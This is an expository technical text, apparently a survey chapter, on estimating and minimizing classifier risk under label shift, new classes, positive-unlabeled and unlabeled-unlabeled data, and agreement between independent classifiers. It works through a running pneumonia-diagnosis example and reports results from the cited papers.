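The proof is one line, because the estimate is linear in $\hat q_t$, which is then the only random quantity and has expectation $q_t$. The result holds even for a batch of one image. Bai and colleagues show that with a finite source sample of size $n$, the bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. This bias does not average out over time, because every round uses the same source data.

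The condition on per-class risks is hard for a flexible model to meet, because $\hat R_j$ falls far below $R_j$ once a network has memorized the source patients. The experiments of Bai and colleagues use logistic regression, for which this is less of a problem.

The model is updated by gradient descent with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\Pi\big[\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\hat R_t(\theta_t)\big],$$

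where $\Pi$ returns the parameters to the allowed set if a step takes them outside it. The parameters $\theta_t$ come from earlier batches, so they satisfy the first condition if the batches are independent. The new parameters $\theta_{t+1}$ do not satisfy it for $S_t$, and the hospital must wait for the next batch to get an unbiased estimate of their risk.

### Negative priors

Small batches often give impossible estimates of the prior. With the classifier from the example and a batch of 10 images, the estimated prior is $(h/10-0.05)/0.75$, where $h$ is the number of flagged images. When 2% of patients have pneumonia, about 51% of batches have no flagged images, which gives an estimate of $-6.7\%$.

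Bai and colleagues keep the negative values because they balance the batches in which the estimate is too high. Replacing them with zero, as Lipton and colleagues do with negative training weights, would raise the average estimate from 2% to 5.4%. Keeping them leaves the estimate unbiased but creates a problem for training.

If the loss is convex in the parameters, each per-class risk $R_j$ is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. A weighted sum of these risks is also convex if the weights are positive, but it may not be if a weight is negative. Suppose that one image feature occurs only in pneumonia patients, so its coefficient in the model affects only the loss on those patients. In a batch where the estimated prior of pneumonia is $-6.7\%$, increasing that loss lowers the estimated risk, so the gradient step moves the coefficient in a direction that makes the model worse on those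 patients.

The expected risk has no such problem, because its coefficients are the true priors, which are never negative. This is enough for a guarantee. Let $g_t=\nabla\hat R_t(\theta_t)$, and let $u$ be any fixed parameters in the allowed set. A gradient step satisfies

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-u\|^2\le\|\theta_t-u\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-u)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

This is ordinary geometry and holds for any vector $g_t$, whether or not it is the gradient of a convex function. Adding it up over $T$ rounds gives

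$$\sum_{t=1}^T g_t\cdot(\theta_t-u)\le\frac{\Gamma^2}{2\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_{t=1}^T\|g_t\|^2,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the diameter of the allowed set. Because the estimate is unbiased, the average of $g_t$ given $\theta_t$ is the true gradient $\nabla R_t(\theta_t)$. Because the true risk is convex, $R_t(\theta_t)-R_t(u)\le\nabla R_t(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_t-u)$. The sum on the left therefore bounds, in expectation, how much more risk the updated models incur than $u$. A step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ makes the whole bound proportional to $\sqrt T$.

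Wu and co-authors had already obtained this rate, but Bai and colleagues say that Wu's team had to assume its risk estimate was convex in expectation. They argue that this assumption is hard to verify because the estimate approximates the error rate, which jumps whenever a prediction changes.

### Static and dynamic regret

Regret is the total extra risk that a learner incurs compared with some benchmark. Static regret compares it with the best single model for all rounds together, and dynamic regret compares it with the best model for each round:

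$$\text{static}=\sum_{t=1}^T R_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^T R_t(\theta),\qquad \text{dynamic}=\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[R_t(\theta_t)-\min_\theta R_t(\theta)\Big].$$

Static and dynamic regret can differ greatly. Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia in the first half of the rounds and 90% in the second. The hospital can use either the classifier from the example or a rule that always answers "pneumonia." The classifier's error is 6.5% in the first half and 18.5% in the second, or 12.5% on average, while the rule's error averages 50%. Always using the classifier therefore has a static regret of zero. But the rule's error is only 10% in the second half, so a hospital that switched to it at the halfway point would average 8.25%. Over 1,000 rounds, always using the classifier has a dynamic regret of 42.5.

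No method can keep dynamic regret low if the priors change arbitrarily in every round. Bai and colleagues therefore state their bound in terms of the total change,

$$V_T=\sum_{t=2}^T\|\pi_t-\pi_{t-1}\|_1,$$

and prove that the right step size gives an expected dynamic regret of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

A simpler procedure, which restarts gradient descent every $L$ rounds, shows where these exponents come from. Within a block, the static regret is of order $\sqrt L$, so the $T/L$ blocks contribute about $T/\sqrt L$ in total. Drift adds more regret because no fixed model stays best as the priors change. A drift of size $v$ within a block adds about $v$ in each of its $L$ rounds, so all the drift together adds about $LV_T$. Longer blocks use more data but adapt more slowly. The two terms are equal at $L=(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, where each is $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 rounds and a total change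 of 10, the best block length is 100 rounds, and the regret is of order 1,000, or 0.1 per round.

The average regret per round is of order $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, so it falls to zero only if the total change $V_T$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. Bai and colleagues note that an earlier lower bound by Besbes and colleagues rules out a better rate in the worst case.

In their own method, which does not restart, the step size plays the role of the block length. The best step size is proportional to $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, but the hospital can't compute this size because it never sees the true priors. The full algorithm, ATLAS, therefore runs several copies of gradient descent with step sizes that double from one copy to the next. It averages their parameters, giving more weight to copies with lower estimated risk so far. Nine copies are enough for 10,000 rounds, and the regret has the same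 order as with the best step size. An extension uses patterns in past batches, such as a yearly cycle, and has a smaller regret bound when those patterns predict the current risk well.

These results hold in expectation, so a single run can do worse. Bai and colleagues leave high-probability bounds to future work. Regret, like excess risk, is only a comparison, so low regret does not ensure that the model is accurate.

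### Results on simulated and real streams

Bai and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic data over 10,000 rounds with 100 unlabeled examples per round. The class priors changed slowly in one direction (linear), followed a regular cycle (square and sine), or jumped at random (Bernoulli).

| Average error | Linear | Square | Sine | Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never updated | 7.87% | 7.87% | 7.34% | 7.79% |
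| Wu and co-authors, gradient descent | 6.08% | 7.11% | 6.87% | 6.40% |
| Wu and co-authors, FTH | 4.70% | 6.50% | 6.36% | 6.60% |
| Bai and colleagues, one step size | 5.35% | 6.17% | 6.37% | 5.46% |
| ATLAS | 5.44% | 4.27% | 5.75% | 4.04% |

ATLAS had the lowest error on every stream except the slowly changing one, where one of the older methods did better. Its advantage over a single small step size was greatest under the square and Bernoulli shifts, as dynamic regret theory would suggest. With only one example per round, its error rose to between 5.55% and 6.90%, still below the original model's.

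On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the original model had an error of 20.8% when the class frequencies jumped at random, compared with 17.7% for the earlier gradient method and 15.0% for ATLAS. Results were similar on five other image and text data sets. All of these tests used resampled classes, so label shift held by construction. The paper also includes one task with real changes over time, which uses phone sensors to recognize how people are moving. ATLAS and its extension also had lower errors than the other methods on this task.

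*Fed-ADE* (Park, Joe and colleagues, 2026) uses the same risk estimate in federated learning, where many devices train a model together without sharing their raw data. Each device estimates its own class priors from its unlabeled data and a confusion matrix that a central server supplies. It sets its step size from how much its average prediction and internal features have changed since the last batch, instead of running several copies. It then shares some layers of the network with the other devices and keeps the rest local.

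In simulations with 100 devices and label shift on CIFAR-10, this method reached accuracies of 72.2% to 73.8%, while ATLAS, which each device ran alone, reached 32.3% to 43.7%. Most of this gap remained when the federated system used a fixed, intermediate step size instead of the adaptive one, with accuracies of 70.5% to 71.8%. Park and colleagues state that their method had the highest accuracy in all settings, but under the square shift a smaller fixed step size reached 72.8%, slightly above their method's 72.2%. They also measured accuracy on the batches the devices had just used for updating, a case that the unbiasedness lemma does not cover.

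Their theory also has a gap. They claim the same regret rate as Bai and colleagues, with their own measure of change $\bar S$ in place of $V_T$. But the last term of their printed bound is $\sqrt{\bar S\,T}/\eta$, and the corresponding term in Bai and colleagues is $\sqrt{V_T\,T/\eta}$. With the best step size, the printed bound gives only $\bar S^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, which is weaker than the claimed rate whenever $\bar S$ is smaller than $T$.

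Park and colleagues also tested a shift that violates the estimate's assumption, in which the photographs became increasingly corrupted while the class frequencies stayed about the same. ATLAS's accuracy fell to between 13% and 14%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The federated method uses the same estimate but still reached 64% to 66%. Its shared layers and smaller steps may have limited the damage, since accuracy was only 38% to 41% with the step size fixed at the top of its range.

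## When classes or labels are missing: recovering the risk by subtraction

Label shift requires the labeled data to contain every class that occurs in the target, but sometimes a class is missing. The first hospital may have kept only the records of confirmed pneumonia cases, or the second may treat a disease that the first has never treated. The second hospital's archive still contains the missing class, mixed with classes that the first hospital has on record. If we know the mixture proportions, we can subtract the known classes, and the remainder describes the missing one.

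### Positive and unlabeled data

Suppose the first hospital has images from pneumonia patients and none from healthy ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of target patients with pneumonia, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the distributions of images among target patients with and without it. The archive follows $p_T(x)=\pi p_1(x)+(1-\pi)p_0(x)$, so

$$(1-\pi)\,p_0(x)=p_T(x)-\pi\,p_1(x).$$

The target risk is $\pi\,\mathbb{E}_1[\ell(f(x),1)]+(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_0[\ell(f(x),0)]$, where the subscripts name the class. Substituting for $(1-\pi)p_0$ gives

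$$R_T(f)=\pi\,\mathbb{E}_1[\ell(f(x),1)]+\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(f(x),0)]-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_1[\ell(f(x),0)].$$

The second term treats everyone in the archive as healthy, so it wrongly penalizes the classifier for flagging sick patients. The third term removes that penalty.

Suppose 20% of target patients have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 80% of the confirmed cases and 20% of the archive. Missed cases make up $0.2\times20\%=4\%$ of patients. Correctly flagged cases make up $0.2\times80\%=16\%$, so the other 4 points of the flagged 20% are false alarms. The error is therefore $4\%+4\%=8\%$. Black-box shift estimation gave the same figure for this classifier, but it required labeled healthy patients to find the false-positive rate. Subtraction doesn't require them, but the hospital has to know $\pi$ from another source.

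*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) traces this estimator to du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, who found a version for one family of losses in 2014 and the general form in 2015. Many earlier methods treated unlabeled examples as negatives with reduced weights, which the user had to tune.

The derivation assumes that pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals. Healthy patients can differ between the hospitals in any way, because the archive shows what the second hospital's healthy patients look like. Hammoudeh and Lowd, in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, credit this observation to Sakai and Shimizu.

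Unlabeled images can even be worth more than labeled healthy patients. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that, for suitable losses and model classes, the error bound is tighter without labeled negatives when

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}}<\frac{1-\pi}{\sqrt{n_0}},$$

where $n_1$, $n_0$ and $n_u$ count the positive, negative and unlabeled examples. With $\pi=0.2$, 1,000 confirmed cases and 10,000 archive images, the hospital would need about 2,400 labeled healthy patients to get an equally tight bound from ordinary training. With an unlimited archive, it would need 16,000.

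### A new class in the target

Now suppose the first hospital has labeled examples of several classes, but some of the second hospital's patients have a disease that is not among them. Zhang and colleagues assume that the target is a mixture,

$$P_T=\theta\,P_K+(1-\theta)\,P_{\text{new}},$$

where $P_K$ is the distribution of the labeled data and $\theta$ is the share of known classes in the target. They call this the class shift condition. If several diseases are new, the model treats them as one class.

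The images of new-class patients satisfy $(1-\theta)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)=p_T(x)-\theta\,p_K(x)$, and the same substitution as before gives

$$R_T(f)=\theta\,\mathbb{E}_K[\,\ell(f(x),y)-\ell(f(x),\text{new})\,]+\mathbb{E}_T[\,\ell(f(x),\text{new})\,].$$

Suppose known classes make up 80% of the target, and the model flags 5% of known-class inputs and 22% of all target inputs as new. Flagged known-class inputs are $0.8\times5\%=4\%$ of the target, so flagged new-class inputs are the other 18%. The new class makes up 20% of the target, so the model detects $18/20=90\%$ of it. If the model also confuses 3% of known-class inputs with another known class, its target error is $0.8\times8\%+0.2\times10\%=8.4\%$.

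The calculation is sensitive to $\theta$:

| Assumed share of known classes | Implied detection rate for the new class | Estimated target error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73% | 12.8% |
| 80% (true) | 90% | 8.4% |
| 85% | 118% | 4.1% |

The hospital can reject the last row because a detection rate of 118% is impossible, but it can't reject the first, because 73% is an ordinary rate. Each percentage point added to $\theta$ lowers the estimated error by 0.87 points.

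The estimate also fails if the known classes look different at the second hospital. Suppose a new scanner makes the model flag 7% of known-class patients there instead of 5%. The flagged share of the archive rises to 23.6%, and the formula counts the extra false alarms as detections of the new class, which gives an implied detection rate of 98%. The estimated error falls from 8.4% to 6.8%, while the true error rises to 10%.

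Zhang and colleagues can handle a change in the known classes if only the class frequencies differ. They replace $\theta$ with a separate target share for each known class, which allows for both label shift and a new class. The hospital then has to estimate several proportions instead of one.

### A loss that keeps training convex

The subtracted term makes training harder. Let $g(x)$ be a score that is high when the model favors pneumonia, and let $\psi$ be a convex surrogate loss, so that the loss is $\psi(g(x))$ for a sick patient and $\psi(-g(x))$ for a healthy one. The risk for positive and unlabeled data then contains $-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_1[\psi(-g(x))]$. The minus sign can make the risk non-convex, as negative priors can under label shift.

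The remedy is to choose a loss with

$$\psi(z)-\psi(-z)=-z\quad\text{for all }z.$$

The two terms over confirmed cases then combine into a linear one, and the risk becomes

$$-\pi\,\mathbb{E}_1[g(x)]+\mathbb{E}_T[\psi(-g(x))],$$

which is convex in the scores. It is also convex in the parameters if the scores depend linearly on them. The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ satisfies the condition, as does the squared loss $(1-z)^2/4$. The ordinary hinge loss $\max(0,1-z)$ does not, since at $z=0.5$ the difference is $-1$ instead of $-0.5$.

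Zhang and colleagues use the same condition with several classes. They train one score $g_k$ for each of the $K$ known classes and one for the new class, and predict the class with the highest score. Their risk is

$$\theta\,\mathbb{E}_K[\,g_{\text{new}}(x)-g_y(x)\,]+\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\psi(g_{\text{new}}(x))+\sum_{k=1}^K\psi(-g_k(x))\Big].$$

Labeled examples raise the score of their own class and lower the score of the new class. The second term treats every unlabeled example as a member of the new class, so unlabeled examples raise that class's score and lower the scores of the known classes.

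### Estimating the mixture proportion

If the hospital doesn't know $\theta$, it can get an upper limit from the model's flags. The model leaves 95% of known-class patients unflagged, and these patients make up $0.95\,\theta$ of the target. Only 78% of target patients are unflagged, so $\theta$ is at most $78/95\approx82\%$. The limit is slightly above the true 80% because some unflagged patients belong to the new class. For a group of images where the new class never occurs, the group's share of target patients divided by its share of known-class patients would be exactly $\theta$.

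Mixture-proportion estimation generalizes this search. We remove a trial share $t$ of the known-class distribution from the target and examine the remainder,

$$\frac{p_T(x)-t\,p_K(x)}{1-t}.$$

If $t$ is too large, the remainder is negative for some images, so it is not a probability distribution. The estimate of $\theta$ is the largest $t$ for which the remainder is a probability distribution.

This gives the right answer only if no share of the new class follows the known-class distribution, an assumption called irreducibility. Suppose one in twenty new-disease patients has an image drawn from the same distribution as the known classes. The archive then fits known-class shares of 80% and 81% equally well, and the search returns 81%. The estimated error would be about 7.5% instead of 8.4%. More unlabeled images would not correct this, because both shares are consistent with the same distribution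 of images.

Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm by Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari. The algorithm represents each distribution by its averages in a kernel function space, as kernel mean matching does, and measures how far the remainder is from the nearest valid distribution. It then searches for the value of $t$ at which this distance begins to rise. With finite samples the distance rises gradually, so the algorithm needs a threshold to decide where the rise begins.

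Guaranteeing a rate of convergence requires a stronger condition, separability. Some function in the kernel space must have an average over the new class that is within $\beta$ of its minimum, and an average over the known classes that exceeds that level by at least a margin $\alpha$. In other words, some known-class images must lie where new-class images rarely occur. The estimation error then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\min(n_l,n_u)}$, where $n_l$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled examples. If $\beta$ is not zero, the guarantee also allows an overestimate that more data does not remove. With $\theta=80\%$, $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.01$, it allows an estimate of up to about 82%.

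The algorithm works poorly on inputs with many dimensions, so Zhang and colleagues first reduced each input to the output probabilities of a trained model. On handwritten digits, the estimates were close to the true share as it varied from 10% to 90%. Using a wrong share lowered the classifier's performance, but a value that was too high did much less harm than one that was too low. For neural networks, they chose the $\theta$ with the lowest training loss instead of estimating it. That may produce a good classifier, but a risk computed with such a $\theta$ is not guaranteed to equal the target risk.

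### How much labeled and unlabeled data

Zhang and colleagues prove a uniform bound for kernel models with coefficient length at most $\Lambda$ and feature length at most $r$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the target surrogate risk exceeds its estimate by at most

$$\frac{2(K+1)\Lambda r+6\Lambda r\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n_l}}+\frac{2(K+1)L\Lambda r+3(K+1)B\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n_u}},$$

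where $B$ is the largest value of $\psi$ and $L$ limits how fast it changes. With the squared loss, five known classes and $\Lambda=r=1$, both $B$ and $L$ are 1, and the bound at 95% confidence is as follows.

| Labeled examples | Unlabeled inputs | Labeled part | Unlabeled part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 1.33 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1.33 | 0.16 | 1.49 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

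The loss is a sum over six scores and can reach 6, so the bound in the first row gives very little information about the risk. With 500 labels, the bound cannot fall below 1.33, however large the archive is. The bound also assumes that $\theta$ is known, so the effect of any error in $\theta$ must be added to it.

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with samples of the size in the first row, training on 500 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled examples. They used nine data sets and treated a random half of the classes in each as new. They measured macro-F1, a score out of 100 that reflects how well a method finds the members of each class without false alarms, counting all classes equally. Their method had the highest average score on eight of the nine data sets. On vehicle-sensor readings it scored 77.3, against 54.1 for the best of six competitors, and on handwritten digits it scored 80.7 against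 75.4. On the ninth, it scored 88.4 and a competitor scored 89.9.

Two of the competitors also used unlabeled data, but they often did worse than methods that didn't. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the competitors' default settings were the cause. Their own method's scores improved as the archive grew from 250 to 1,500 inputs, while one competitor's stayed flat or fell.

With neural networks, they measured how often a new-class image gets a higher novelty score than a known-class one. On CIFAR-10, this happened 85.2% of the time with their method and 69.9% with the best competitor, but on two sets of digit images the leading methods were within 0.2 points of each other. They took the competitors' figures from an earlier paper. All of these tests created the new class by withholding labels from an existing data set, which guaranteed that the class shift condition held.

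### Subtracting more than once

Sometimes the positive class changes between source and target. Spammers, for example, alter their messages to get past filters, while ordinary mail stays much the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd show how to recover the target risk from labeled source positives and unlabeled data from both distributions, if the negative class stays fixed and the class priors are known.

Suppose the second hospital faces a new strain of pneumonia that looks different on an X-ray. At the first hospital, 10% of patients have the old strain, and the classifier flags 80% of them and 12.5% of all patients. Subtracting the true positives gives the false-positive rate, $(0.125-0.1\times0.8)/0.9=5\%$. At the second hospital, 20% of patients have the new strain and the classifier flags 14% of the archive. Subtracting the false positives gives the detection rate for the new strain, $(0.14-0.8\times0.05)/0.2=50\%$.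 The classifier misses the other 50% of new-strain cases, so the target error is $0.2\times50\%+0.8\times5\%=14\%$. If the hospital had assumed label shift, it would have inferred that only 12% of patients were sick and estimated the error at 6.8%.

The old and new strains need not share any images. But if both the positive and negative classes change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or assumptions.

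Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, study a gap that involves only part of a class. In one of their examples, the source has pictures of landbirds on land and on water, but pictures of waterbirds only on land. A model trained on these would conclude that any bird on water is a landbird. In the target, pictures with a water background are a mixture of landbirds, which the source shows, and waterbirds, which it doesn't. Among them, the probability that picture $x$ shows a landbird is

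$$\rho\,\frac{p_S(x\mid\text{landbird, water})}{p_T(x\mid\text{water})},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of landbirds in the target's water pictures. This requires each combination of bird and background to look the same in both distributions. Since $\rho$ is a mixture proportion, the pictures alone limit it only from above. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method of Ying and colleagues was more accurate than ignoring the gap or assuming ordinary label shift.

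### Two unlabeled sets and no labels

Subtraction can work even if nobody has labeled a single patient. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, consider two unlabeled sets, A and B, in which the classes look the same but have different known priors $\pi_A>\pi_B$. The distributions of the two sets give two equations in the unknowns $p_1$ and $p_0$. Solving them and substituting into the target risk gives

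$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_A[\,a\,\ell(f(x),1)+b\,\ell(f(x),0)\,]+\mathbb{E}_B[\,c\,\ell(f(x),0)+d\,\ell(f(x),1)\,],$$

with the coefficients

$$a=\frac{(1-\pi_B)\,\pi}{\pi_A-\pi_B},\quad b=-\frac{\pi_B(1-\pi)}{\pi_A-\pi_B},\quad c=\frac{\pi_A(1-\pi)}{\pi_A-\pi_B},\quad d=-\frac{(1-\pi_A)\,\pi}{\pi_A-\pi_B}.$$

$\pi$ is still the share of positives in the target. The formula reduces to ordinary supervised learning when $\pi_A=1$ and $\pi_B=0$, and to the formula for positive and unlabeled data when $\pi_A=1$ and $\pi_B=\pi$.

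Suppose set B is the second hospital's archive, in which 20% of patients have pneumonia, and set A comes from a nearby lung clinic, where 60% do. The classifier flags 50% of the clinic's images and 20% of the archive's. The coefficients are 0.4, $-0.4$, 1.2 and $-0.2$, so the estimated error is $0.4\times0.5-0.4\times0.5+1.2\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=8\%$, which is again correct.

The archive alone would not be enough, even with a known prior. If 20% of patients are sick and the classifier flags 20%, it may have flagged exactly the sick ones, with an error of zero, or only healthy ones, with an error of 40%. Lu and colleagues prove that, if the classes don't overlap, no choice of $a$ and $b$ makes the average of $a\,\ell(f(x),1)+b\,\ell(f(x),0)$ over a single set equal the target risk for every classifier. With the zero-one loss, answering "pneumonia" for everyone has risk $1-\pi$, so $b$ must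 be $1-\pi$. Never answering it has risk $\pi$, so $a$ must be $\pi$. The formula then gives a perfect classifier a risk of $\pi_A(1-\pi)+(1-\pi_A)\pi$ instead of zero.

Every coefficient has $\pi_A-\pi_B$ in its denominator, so the estimate is noisy when $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are close. With 1,000 images in each set, the 8% estimate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If only 25% of the clinic's patients had pneumonia, the standard error would be 12 points, and restoring the original precision would take about 32 times as many images. Lu and colleagues' error bound also grows in proportion to $1/(\pi_A-\pi_B)$.

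Their trained networks lost less accuracy than this might suggest. On handwritten digits sorted into two groups, the test error was 2.3% with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, 3.0% with 0.8 and 0.2, and 4.2% with 0.7 and 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding errors were 10.1%, 10.8% and 11.9%. Using priors up to 20% too high or too low changed the error on digits by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A network can learn nearly the right boundary from slightly wrong priors, but the estimate of its error can still be far off. If the hospital believed that 70% of the clinic's patients had pneumonia instead of 60%, it would estimate the classifier's error at 12.8% instead of 8%.

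### Two unlabeled sets under distribution shift

Lu and colleagues assume that each class has the same distribution in training and in use. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, from September 2026, removes this assumption by using the two unlabeled target sets mentioned earlier. The target sets can be small, but the method also needs two unlabeled sets from the source. The user must know the class priors of all four sets and the target prior $\pi$.

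The method gives each input and label the weight $w(x,y)=p_T(x,y)/p_S(x,y)$, which can correct any shift within the range of the source. Because the labels are unobserved, the method rewrites the weighted risk using the four coefficients for the source sets. It fits the weights by least squares, as in direct ratio fitting, and rewrites each class's term in the same way. Training alternates between updating the weights and the classifier, and also minimizes the unweighted risk estimate from the target sets.

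The experiments used two source sets of 2,500 examples each and two target sets of 50 to 150 each, plus 100 validation examples per target set. The priors ranged from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. In the tasks marked "new types," the target contained kinds of digits, clothes or objects that the source lacked. In those marked "changed labels," some kinds belonged to opposite classes in source and target. The diabetes task used survey respondents from different racial groups.

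| Accuracy | With weights | Same method without weights | Target sets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, new types | 74.8% | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| Digits, changed labels | 72.1% | 69.2% | 73.3% |
| Clothes, new types | 96.2% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| Clothes, changed labels | 88.4% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, new types | 82.9% | 82.8% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10, changed labels | 71.3% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Diabetes | 70.9% | 71.2% | 63.0% |

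The weights raised accuracy by up to 2.9 points over the same method without them, but by less than one point in most tasks. When labels had changed, ignoring the source data worked better for digits and clothes. On CIFAR-10 and diabetes, having source data helped more than adding the weights.

The method also depends on the priors. With true priors of 0.7 and 0.3, randomly raising or lowering each prior given to the method by 0.195 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with new types from 84.0% to 76.1%. These errors could make two sets appear to have almost the same prior. Raising all the priors by 0.195 kept the gap between them the same, and accuracy fell only to 82.3%.

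### Estimates below zero

A risk is never negative, but all of these estimates can be, because they subtract an average over one sample from an average over another. With positive and unlabeled data, the difference

$$\frac1{n_u}\sum_{j}\ell(f(x'_j),0)-\frac{\pi}{n_1}\sum_{i}\ell(f(x_i),0)$$

estimates the share of the risk that comes from healthy patients. The $x'_j$ are archive images and the $x_i$ are confirmed cases. Its expectation is at least zero for any fixed model. A flexible model, however, can learn to tell the particular confirmed cases in the training set from everything else.

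Suppose a network has memorized these cases and flags no other image. It makes no mistakes on the confirmed cases, so the first term of the risk is zero. It flags none of the archive but all of the confirmed cases, so with $\pi=0.2$ the estimated error is $0-0.2\times1=-20\%$. On new patients the network misses every case of pneumonia, so its true error is 20%. With an unbounded loss such as the logistic loss, training can push the estimate toward minus infinity by raising the scores of the memorized cases.

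Kiryo and colleagues observed this with 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The problem did not appear with a linear model. With a small neural network, the training estimate fell below zero, while the test risk fell at first and then rose.

They replace the difference with zero whenever it is negative:

$$\tilde R(f)=\frac{\pi}{n_1}\sum_i\ell(f(x_i),1)+\max\Big\{0,\;\frac1{n_u}\sum_j\ell(f(x'_j),0)-\frac{\pi}{n_1}\sum_i\ell(f(x_i),0)\Big\}.$$

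This estimate is never below the unbiased one and is sometimes above it, so on average it is too high. For a model fixed in advance, the bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow. For the 8% classifier, with 1,000 confirmed cases and 10,000 archive images, the chance that the difference is negative is less than one in a billion. The correction therefore almost never changes the estimate for an ordinary fixed model. A biased estimate can still produce a better classifier, because the correction takes effect mainly on models that have adapted to the training sample, for which the unbiased estimate was already unreliable.

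The memorizing network's corrected estimate is zero, which is still below the good classifier's 8%, so the formula does not rule it out. In practice, much of the protection against memorization comes from the training procedure. Kiryo and colleagues compute the difference on small batches, and when it is negative for a batch, they take a step that raises the difference instead of one that lowers the total. Training therefore tends to reverse direction before the network has memorized everything.

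Hammoudeh and Lowd instead use the absolute value of the difference, which penalizes negative values and needs no special training procedure. The memorizing network's estimated risk is then 20%. They found that using the absolute value gave similar or slightly better accuracy than using the maximum. But a network that also memorized and flagged a fifth of the archive images could bring the difference to zero, so neither correction gives a guarantee for a class of models that can fit anything.

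Kiryo and colleagues trained classifiers on four data sets with 1,000 labeled positives each. The unbiased estimate led to overfitting on all four, and the correction removed it. On three, the corrected method also beat ordinary training with a limited number of labeled negatives. Setting the prior too low did more harm than setting it too high, and on some data sets a prior 10% or 20% too high gave the best classifier. The researchers suggest that a higher prior triggers the correction more often, which further limits overfitting. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still starts from these estimators and notes that the difference can fall far below zero.

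For evaluation, the hospital should look at the difference before correcting it, because the correction replaces negative values with zero and so hides evidence of a wrong assumption. The model cannot have memorized held-out data, so a clearly negative value there means that the assumed proportion or the mixture assumption is wrong. In the new-disease example with $\theta=85\%$, the estimated share of target patients whose new disease the model misses is $0.78-0.85\times0.95\approx-2.8\%$. With 10,000 held-out inputs from each hospital, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.5 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the negative value.

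## When the target may be far from the source: using independent views of the input

The estimates so far all assume that something stays the same between the labeled data and the target, such as the probability of pneumonia given an image, or the distribution of images within a class. If the second hospital has different equipment and different patients, all of these assumptions may fail. Estimating an error rate without labels still requires some assumption, but it can be about the target alone. If several classifiers make their mistakes independently on the target, the hospital can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree, however different the source was.

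### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three classifiers predict pneumonia from different evidence: an X-ray, a blood test and a recording of the patient's cough. Each is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients, and their errors are independent given whether the patient is sick. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $a_X$ and $a_B$ are the accuracies of the X-ray and blood classifiers, their agreement rate is

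$$g_{XB}=a_Xa_B+(1-a_X)(1-a_B),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2g_{XB}-1=(2a_X-1)(2a_B-1).$$

The hospital runs all three on its unlabeled patients. The X-ray and blood classifiers agree on 74% of them, the X-ray and cough classifiers on 66%, and the blood and cough classifiers on 62%. The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve the X-ray classifier and dividing by the other one gives

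$$(2a_X-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64,$$

so $2a_X-1=0.8$ and the X-ray classifier is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for the blood classifier and 70% for the cough classifier. With 10,000 unlabeled patients, the standard error of the 90% figure is about 0.8 percentage points, the same as with about 1,450 labeled patients.

Two classifiers would not be enough, because an agreement rate of 74% is consistent with accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also with 100% and 74%.

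### What agreement cannot reveal

The equation for $a_X$ has a second solution, $2a_X-1=-0.8$. If the three classifiers were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they would agree exactly as often as before. The hospital therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether the classifiers are mostly right or mostly wrong. It has to determine this another way, for example by assuming that the X-ray classifier is better than chance.

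The independence assumption can fail too. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), an early paper on the spectral version of this method, suggests that it may nearly hold for advisers who did not communicate, or for algorithms that use different designs or different sources of information. But some patients are hard to diagnose from any evidence. Suppose the X-ray and blood classifiers are still 90% and 80% accurate, but they are both wrong on 5% of patients instead of 2%. They now agree on 80% of patients, and the other two agreement rates stay the same. The calculation then gives accuracies of about 95% for the X-ray classifier, 84% for the blood classifier and 68% for the cough classifier. The X-ray classifier's apparent error is half its true error, and data from more patients would not correct these estimates.

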